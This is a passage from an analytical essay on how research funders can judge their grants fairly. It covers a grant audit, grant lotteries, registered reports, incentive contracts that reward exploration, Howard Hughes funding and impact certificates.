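Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. How good that is depends on what happened to the six that left few traces.

| Treatment of the six unknown grants | Share of grants that met expectations | Share of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 65% (11 of 17) | 63% |
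| Count them as failures | 48% (11 of 23) | 41% |
| Count them as successes | 74% (17 of 23) | 76% |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Treating those as unknown too widens the possible range to 39–79%. He was at first inclined to treat missing information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up, he found that some recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

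Sempere described the result as a success rate of 30–40%, which he found intuitively disappointing, though he added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Nobody could settle this from the audit, because it had no forecast of how many grants would succeed. If the fund had expected 80% of its grants to meet their aims, it would have reason to worry, but if it had expected 20%, it would have been too pessimistic.

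The five categories also don't measure value. A grant that did twice as well as expected and one that did a thousand times as well would both count as "better than expected", although the second could be worth more than the other 22 grants combined. Some ratings also rely on proxies for impact. A $39,000 grant supported Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos' average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant better than expected. But he pointed out that its impact probably depends on whether the videos lead to more researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which is difficult to measure.

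Sempere shared his verdicts on individual grants with some of the fund's managers but published only two of them. He thought most recipients had taken risky bets with a high expected value, and that a mistaken public verdict could do them disproportionate harm. His choice was considerate, but it means outsiders can't check the other 21 verdicts.

### Auditing every grant or a random sample

An audit that covers every grant removes survivorship bias, because nobody chooses which projects to examine. A random sample does the same for less money. (Pairing successes with failures, as Project SAPPHO did, helps to explain results but can't show how common they are.)

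Whether it is better to audit every grant quickly or study a random sample thoroughly depends on the size of the portfolio. Sempere deliberately kept his searches brief, and the six grants with unknown outcomes left him with a range of 26 percentage points, or 13 either side of the middle. If he had instead investigated eight of the 23 grants, chosen at random, until he knew how each had turned out, his margin of error would have been about 29 points either way, assuming about half of all the grants had met expectations. The quick audit was therefore more informative. With 230 grants, a quick audit that left the same share unknown would still have a range of 26 points, but a thorough study of 80 randomly chosen grants would have a margin of only about 9 points either way, because a larger sample reduces sampling error.

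A small sample, like Project Retrosight's, can easily miss rare hits. A funder could therefore look quickly at every grant to find the hits, and study a random sample carefully to learn how the ordinary grants turned out.

Larger evaluations have missing answers too. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) gives small grants for unusually risky research through a scheme called 1000 Ideas. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) surveyed all 102 people who had received one, and 63 replied. It says about a fifth reported failure, meaning that the original approach had not worked as planned. Vingre's own summary, *Funding high-risk research*, puts the share that failed to achieve their original objectives at about a quarter. If it was a quarter of the 63, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 15% to 54%, depending on what happened to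 the other 39 projects. Recipients were also judging their own work, although a scheme that openly welcomes failure gives them less reason to hide it.

### Reviewing decisions without the results

Even when an audit finds every failure, reviewers can still blame people for bad luck. To prevent this, a funder can ask reviewers to grade its past decisions from the original proposals and notes, with the results removed. Hiding the results deals with both hindsight bias and outcome bias, and a similar step made judgements fairer in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment.

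The files should include rejected proposals as well as funded ones, because a reviewer who sees only famous projects can guess how they ended. Even then, some reviewers will recognise the work. The 1000 Ideas scheme faces a similar problem in hiding applicants' names from its reviewers. One reviewer told Vingre and colleagues that only seven other people could do the same work, and that he or she had tried to guess who wrote two of the proposals and got one right. Results may be harder to hide than names, since a reviewer who knows the field will often have heard about a success.

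Hiding the result from reviewers discards evidence that can show what the funder knew or got wrong. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to grade the decision first, then read the result and write down how they would change the grade and why. If they lower it, they should be able to point to something the funder could have known at the time.

### Registered reports

Some journals offer registered reports, for which scientists submit their question and methods for review before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results are, provided the scientists follow the plan. Reviewers can't favour a paper because its results are positive, and the scientists have less reason to leave a null result unpublished or try different analyses until one shows an effect.

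Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

If 44 of 100 studies supported their hypothesis and journals published all 44, they could reach 96% only by publishing two of the other 56. Flexible analysis might instead have made some of the 56 positive. Scheel and colleagues think that a reduction in both selective publication and flexible analysis is a plausible part of the explanation for the difference.

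It may not be the whole explanation, because scientists chose which format to use. They may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, including attempts to repeat surprising findings, and such hypotheses would fail more often in any journal. The share of positive results among ordinary papers also depends on which papers researchers count and how. Another comparison in psychology put that share at 79%, against 64% for papers with plans registered in advance, some of which were registered reports. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended and set out to match registered reports closely with ordinary papers.

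The format also has limits. Reviewers can ensure that a study will give an informative answer without asking whether anyone needs that answer. The format suits studies that test a clear hypothesis, but a team that screens thousands of soil bacteria may have no particular hypothesis to register.

### Lotteries among comparable proposals

Some funders now openly award grants partly by lottery. Usually, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Funders do this to avoid treating small differences in scores as differences in merit. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis which found that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with a different set of reviewers.

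Uncertain scores do not by themselves justify a lottery. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that a funder with a complete and correct model of the probabilities can always do at least as well by funding the proposals with the highest expected value as by randomising. They argue for randomising because funders have no such model.

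Suppose a funder can make only one grant and estimates the quality of two proposals at 60–80 and 65–85. The ranges overlap, so either proposal could be better, and a funder that chooses between them itself may choose the worse one. A coin toss gives it an even chance of choosing the better one, whichever that is.

The usual version of the lottery, however, can reject a proposal even when the funder is confident that it is better than one that gets funded. Suppose a third proposal has a range of 90–95, and the threshold for entering the draw is 60. The funder might then draw the proposal rated 60–80 and reject the one rated 90–95. The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids this by funding every proposal whose range lies entirely above the funding line and drawing only among those whose range includes the line. Goldberg and colleagues propose a more complicated method that protects against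 the worst case. In simulations based on real review scores, it did better than the Swiss method in the worst case and about as well on average.

A draw that is too wide wastes what reviewers know. In the earlier example of 500 ranked proposals, funding the top 100 would produce 40 successes. Drawing 100 at random from the top 200 would produce 37 on average, and drawing them from all 500 would produce only 26.

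Wang found a similar loss from random selection in real data, using 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. The study compared rules for rescuing rejected papers, each of which could pick a number equal to 10% of the papers accepted that year. The papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw would have. But the draw was from all the rejected papers, so the result does not test a lottery among papers with nearly equal scores.

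Wang mainly examined the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the random draw. This is evidence against one popular argument for golden tickets, although no reviewer in the data was using one. Golden tickets might still be good at finding rare hits, because Wang compared averages and could find later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

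#### What the trials have found

A lottery also helps evaluators measure what a grant changed, because applicants who win and lose the same draw differ only by chance. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers among 88 researchers who had entered a draw at the Health Research Council of New Zealand. Over an average of 3.8 years, winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations.

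The money may still have made a difference. The 95% interval for papers runs from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or increased it by more than a third. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, told HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive but an important proof of concept. A study would need far more people to detect an effect on rare hits.

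The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used its lottery to test its own jury. From 2017, the jury for its Experiment! grants picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation says staff then put all the eligible proposals, including the jury's picks, into a drum and drew further winners. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) recounts a talk in which Ulrike Bischler, a programme director at the foundation, reported that projects chosen by the jury and those drawn by lottery had very similar publications, patents and effects on careers.

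This is some reassurance that the lottery did not fund much weaker work. But the drum contained the jury's favourites, so the two groups may have overlapped in quality more than they would in a strict comparison. The scheme also made only 183 grants, including those from before the lottery. Even if the jury had been twice as good as chance at finding hits, the difference would probably not have been detectable in so small a sample.

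Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded small grants in the humanities and social sciences by lottery among applicants who pass a quality threshold. About 60% pass, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. The share of awards to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change seems to come from who applied rather than how the academy chose among them. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to learn about the research itself.

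The Austrian scheme also draws lots among proposals that its jury considers worth funding. Vingre and colleagues found that under the lottery, applicants' past citations mattered less for success and the novelty of their earlier work mattered more. A fair draw can't favour novelty among the proposals in it, so any real effect must come from which proposals reached the draw, or from the removal of a bias against novel work. Vingre and colleagues call the results indicative because few proposals reached the draw.

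They also looked for signs that the scheme was funding riskier research. After the awards, citation results varied more among its winners than among winners of the fund's standard grants (standard deviations of 3.01 and 2.45), which they take as evidence of a high-risk portfolio. But the scheme's unsuccessful applicants had a standard deviation of 2.97, so most of the extra variation may come from the kind of researcher who applies.

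FWF has said it will continue the scheme and keep the option of a lottery if its budget allows. Applicants broadly accept the lottery, but in the survey, 81% of those who had won a grant and 57% of those who had not called it an acceptable way to allocate this money. Some of that gap could reflect who chose to reply. Outcome bias would also produce this pattern, since both groups were judging the same procedure.

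## Rewarding results or rewarding good bets

Funders' judgements decide who gets the next grant, so they influence which projects people are willing to try. Suppose a funder promises each wheat team $1 million for a compound that works and nothing otherwise. If each team has a one in ten chance of success, the offer is worth $100,000 on average. But most people with rent to pay would rather have a salary of $80,000 than a 10% chance of $1 million. The funder would have to offer a much larger prize to attract them, and the plant team would still get nothing for an equally good bet.

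If the funder pays both teams a salary instead, bad luck doesn't reduce their pay. But a lazy team could do very little for four years, report that it found nothing, and point out that nine in ten such projects fail.

### What a reward should depend on

In 1979 the economists Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell separately worked out what pay should depend on when an employer can't watch an employee directly. Under their informativeness principle, pay should depend on anything that gives information about what the employee did, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016). Holmström (2016) adds in *Pay for Performance and Beyond* that employers should leave out anything that gives no such information.

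A rise in the oil price makes almost every oil company profitable, whether or not its chief executive is any good. An oil company should therefore compare its results with those of other oil companies before it pays its chief executive a bonus. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that many companies don't make this comparison.

A research funder can make the same kind of comparison. Suppose a team uses a new machine to screen bacteria and finds 12 promising compounds, twice as many as last year. If similar teams with the same machine found 20 on average, the result is less impressive than the doubling suggests. The comparison removes luck that all the teams share, but not luck that affects only one team, such as a student's lucky soil sample.

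The principle also gives the funder a reason to look beyond results. If the plant team finds nothing, its laboratory notebooks can show how many extracts it tested and how carefully, which helps the funder tell a hard-working team from a lazy one.

When results depend heavily on things outside a person's control, the theory recommends more fixed pay and smaller bonuses. Fixed pay also helps when a job has several parts and some are hard to measure. Teachers paid for test scores may neglect creativity, and a scientist who earns a bonus for each paper may split one study into three and skip the checks.

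### Why an early failure can be a good sign

A hard-working scientist may still choose projects that are too safe. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) modelled this problem with two periods of work. In each period, a worker can do nothing useful, use a familiar method, or explore a new method with an unknown chance of success. The employer sees whether she succeeds but not what she tried.

Suppose the familiar method works 60% of the time. The new method has a 45% chance of being one that always works, and otherwise it never works. A scientist who tries the new method first can keep it if it works and go back to the familiar one if it doesn't. Over two periods she can expect

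new method first: 2 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 1.23 successes

familiar method twice: 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 successes

Exploring is slightly better. But if the funder drops anyone who fails in the first period, the totals fall to 0.90 for exploring and 0.96 for the familiar method. A scientist who wants as many successes as possible would then choose the familiar method.

The table shows how likely each record is under the two strategies if the scientist keeps her job.

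| Record | New method first | Familiar method twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success, then success | 45% | 36% |
| Success, then failure | 0% | 24% |
| Failure, then success | 33% | 24% |
| Failure, then failure | 22% | 16% |

If the funder wants her to explore, it should pay nothing for an early success followed by a failure, since only the familiar method produces that record here. An early failure is some evidence that she explored. Manso shows that when the familiar method is tempting enough and the new one is especially likely to fail at first, the best contract even pays for early failure, so someone who fails twice can earn more than someone who succeeds once and then fails.

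A lazy scientist fails too, so the contract must also include a large reward for long-term success, which she is unlikely to get by doing nothing.

The funder also has to commit in advance to keeping the scientist on after an early failure, when it may be tempted to drop her. If she expects to be dropped, she'll choose the familiar method from the start. In Manso's model, encouraging exploration costs more with a series of short contracts than with one long contract, and sometimes short contracts can't encourage it at all.

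Ederer and Manso tested these ideas in a laboratory game in which people looked for the best location for a lemonade stand. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80% of people whose contract tolerated early failure ended up at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those on ordinary performance pay. This supports the theory, but the game always had a best location to find, whereas a scientist who explores may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

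### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had nothing to show in time. It worked, and in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. A scientist who took the same gamble and failed would probably have lost the grant, and few people would know the story.

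The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, tries to make such gambles safer. It funds scientists rather than projects, usually for five years at first, and encourages them to change direction when an idea isn't working. The first review is lenient, and a scientist who isn't renewed gets two more years of reduced funding while looking for other support. A typical NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a specific project for three to five years, and renewal depends more on early results.

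In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed grants from the NIH and elsewhere. They removed scientists who had no close match in the other group, which left 69 Howard Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists.

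By the study's preferred estimate, a Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The appointed scientists and the comparison group did about equally well for the first three years, and a difference appeared only after four or five. A funder that checked after three years would have concluded that the extra freedom made no difference.

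Azoulay and colleagues also looked for signs that the scientists were taking more risks. They counted a paper as a hit if it ranked higher for citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, and as a flop if it ranked lower than all of that earlier work. The Howard Hughes scientists averaged 5.97 hits and 3.48 flops, and the prize winners 4.09 hits and 3.45 flops. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, they estimated that appointment led to 35% more flops. They argue that the extra flops are hard to explain if the institute simply picked the most talented people.

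However, the Howard Hughes scientists also published more papers, which would produce more flops even if each paper was no riskier. Using one method for all these measures, the researchers estimated that papers rose by 26%, flops by 31% and papers in the top 1% by 94%. A given paper was therefore only about 4% more likely to flop (1.31 / 1.26), but more than 50% more likely to reach the top 1% (1.94 / 1.26). This looks more like better work overall than like accepting more risk in exchange for more hits.

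Better work could come from the institute's methods or from its choice of scientists. Before their appointments, the Howard Hughes scientists had averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting can correct for differences in the records, but not for promise that the selection committee saw and that is missing from the records. A comparison with the runners-up would be more convincing, but the researchers had no data on them.

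The Howard Hughes scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the approach would work on a larger scale. Azoulay and colleagues share that doubt, because the programme takes only exceptional scientists and uses a lot of eminent reviewers' time.

### Hits-based giving

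A charity can tolerate failure across its whole portfolio. In a 2016 essay arguing for hits-based giving at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the funder was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure, and that he suspected much of the best philanthropy would fail.

He also listed common rules that the funder would not follow, such as insisting on strong evidence, deferring to expert opinion and expecting to justify every grant fully in writing. Karnofsky reasoned that the best opportunities are often ones that few other people appreciate, so a funder that backs them will often look overconfident and poorly informed.

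Unfortunately, a funder that really is overconfident and poorly informed will look that way too. Suppose each grant from a good funder has a 5% chance of becoming a hit, and each grant from a careless funder has a 1% chance. An outsider who at first thinks a funder is equally likely to be good or careless should still be only about 70% sure that it is careless after seeing twenty of its grants fail in a row.

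Karnofsky suggests some ways to tell a good hits-based funder from an arrogant one without waiting for results. A good funder admits its doubts and studies the case against its own ideas, whereas arrogant people claim certainty and jump to conclusions. Outsiders could look for these habits in a funder's published reasoning, but they have less to examine if the funder doesn't expect to justify itself fully in writing. Karnofsky's answer was to publish the main arguments for and against each decision, the assumptions behind it and the process that led to it.

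None of this shows how often the approach succeeds. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, Wildeford (2016) later proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

### Paying after the results are in

Retroactive funding means paying for research after it has succeeded. By itself this leaves scientists without money while they work, but they can raise it by selling impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for a project. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares the idea to venture capital for charity. For the wheat fungus project, it would work like this:

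1. The bacteria team sells certificates to investors for $3 million and spends the money on its search.
2. If the team finds nothing, the certificates are worthless and the investors lose their money.
3. If the compound works, a foundation estimates its value and buys the certificates from the investors.

The investors pay now because they expect the foundation to pay later. If they think the team has a one in ten chance of success and the foundation would then pay $200 million, the certificates are worth $20 million to them on average. The scientists get their salaries either way, and investors who hold shares in many projects can bear the losses more easily.

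But if the investors know about the rival chemical company, and the foundation pays only for the counterfactual impact of $20 million, the certificates are worth just $2 million on average and nobody will pay $3 million for them. This is the right result, but it requires the foundation to work out what would have happened anyway.

Astral Codex Ten argues that judging finished projects is much easier than predicting which will succeed, since it's obvious that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't. It may be easy to judge whether a project worked, but it can still be very hard to work out what it added.

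The system could also save money if investors are better than foundations at choosing projects. Astral Codex Ten imagines many malaria projects that cost $1 million each, a quarter of which would succeed and produce $5 million each in benefits. A foundation that chose at random would spend $4 million per success. An investor who could pick winners half the time would spend $2 million. If the foundation bought each success from her for $3 million, it would save $1 million and she would make a $1 million profit.

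When everyone can see that a project is good, an investor adds no such insight. The first person to buy the certificates could make a large profit just by being quick. If the scientists keep some of the certificates, more of the profit goes to them, but the foundation still pays more than it would have for an ordinary grant.

### When investors don't pay for harm

Suppose a project has a 50% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 50% chance of harm of 150. Its expected value is

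0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25

so nobody should carry it out. But a foundation would pay up to 100 for the certificates after a success, and after a failure they would be worth 0, however much harm the project did. They are therefore worth 50 to an investor on average. If the project costs 30, investors can expect a profit of 20 from something that makes the world worse.

The main objection in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that these markets may encourage projects that can be expected to do more harm than good. The problem is most serious in fields such as AI safety, where people often disagree about whether a project helps or harms. Careful foundations can't solve it by refusing to buy impact certificates, because the price depends on whoever will pay the most. Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, since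 a bad project needs only one funder, but certificates also let investors profit from lucky results.

Betting against the certificates wouldn't help either. One commenter on the essay considers a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates would be worth $1 million. Their expected value today is $100,000, so anyone who bet that they were worth less would expect to lose money.

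#### Paying only for good bets

One proposed fix is for foundations to pay a project's expected value when it began (its ex ante value) whenever that is lower than the value of the result. The project above had an ex ante value of −25, so foundations would pay nothing for it even if it succeeded. Investors would then have no reason to buy the certificates.

But foundations will usually estimate the ex ante value after the project has succeeded. In Fischhoff's original experiment, learning that something had happened roughly doubled people's estimate of its odds. The same shift would raise the estimated chance of success from 50% to about 66%, and the project's expected value would appear to be about +16. A foundation would then pay 16 after a success, which is worth 8 to investors on average. Paying the ex ante value would therefore greatly reduce the incentive but wouldn't remove it.

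This simple rule would also discourage good long shots. Without a rival company, the bacteria project had a 10% chance of a $200 million benefit, so its ex ante value was $20 million. A foundation that followed the rule would pay $20 million after a success and nothing after a failure. Investors would have an expected payment of $2 million and would refuse to provide the $3 million the project needed, although it was worth almost seven times its cost.

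A foundation could instead pay the full $200 million for any success that had been a good bet. That would attract investors to the bacteria project, but it would make mistakes more costly. If hindsight bias made the harmful project look like a good bet, investors would again expect to receive $50 million.

Both versions rely on the kind of expert judgement that certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. Foundations would still save some work, because they would need to examine only the projects that succeeded.

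#### Deposits and insurance

Commenters on the essay suggest making investors pay for harm directly, through a deposit they would put down before a project began and lose if it did harm. For the harmful project above, a deposit of 150 would give the investors an expected loss of 25, the same as everyone else's, even before counting any costs. But a large deposit could also discourage people from good projects that carry a small risk of serious harm.

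Insurance would let a company with more money take on that risk for a fee. The project would have to buy it before starting, since afterwards everyone would know whether the project had done harm. But no insurer could pay for the worst disasters. Investors might also move to a market that didn't require deposits or insurance, though one commenter doubts that charitable buyers would follow them.

### Early schemes

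The first schemes were closer to prizes than to a full market. In 2022, when Astral Codex Ten was planning to use impact certificates for its own grants, one team was already paying people for good posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Astral Codex Ten thought that these payments would at best encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

The team behind one such contest responded to the objection about harmful projects by saying it would finish the contest but not run another that July, and would set up a working group on the risks. By February 2023, forum members were discussing an impact market on the funding platform Manifund, with a round of small grants for forecasting projects.

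Prizes for posts can't test whether investors choose better than foundations, because no investor has to choose anything. A real market could test this, but it would take a great many projects if each had only a small chance of success.

A market in certificates would also leave useful records. Failed projects would stay on the list of sales, so an evaluator could count them along with the successes. The prices would show what investors had expected before they knew the results. If a success would bring $200 million and the certificates sold for $20 million, investors probably gave the project about one chance in ten. The price would not show how much harm they thought a failure might do, because they would not have to pay for that harm.
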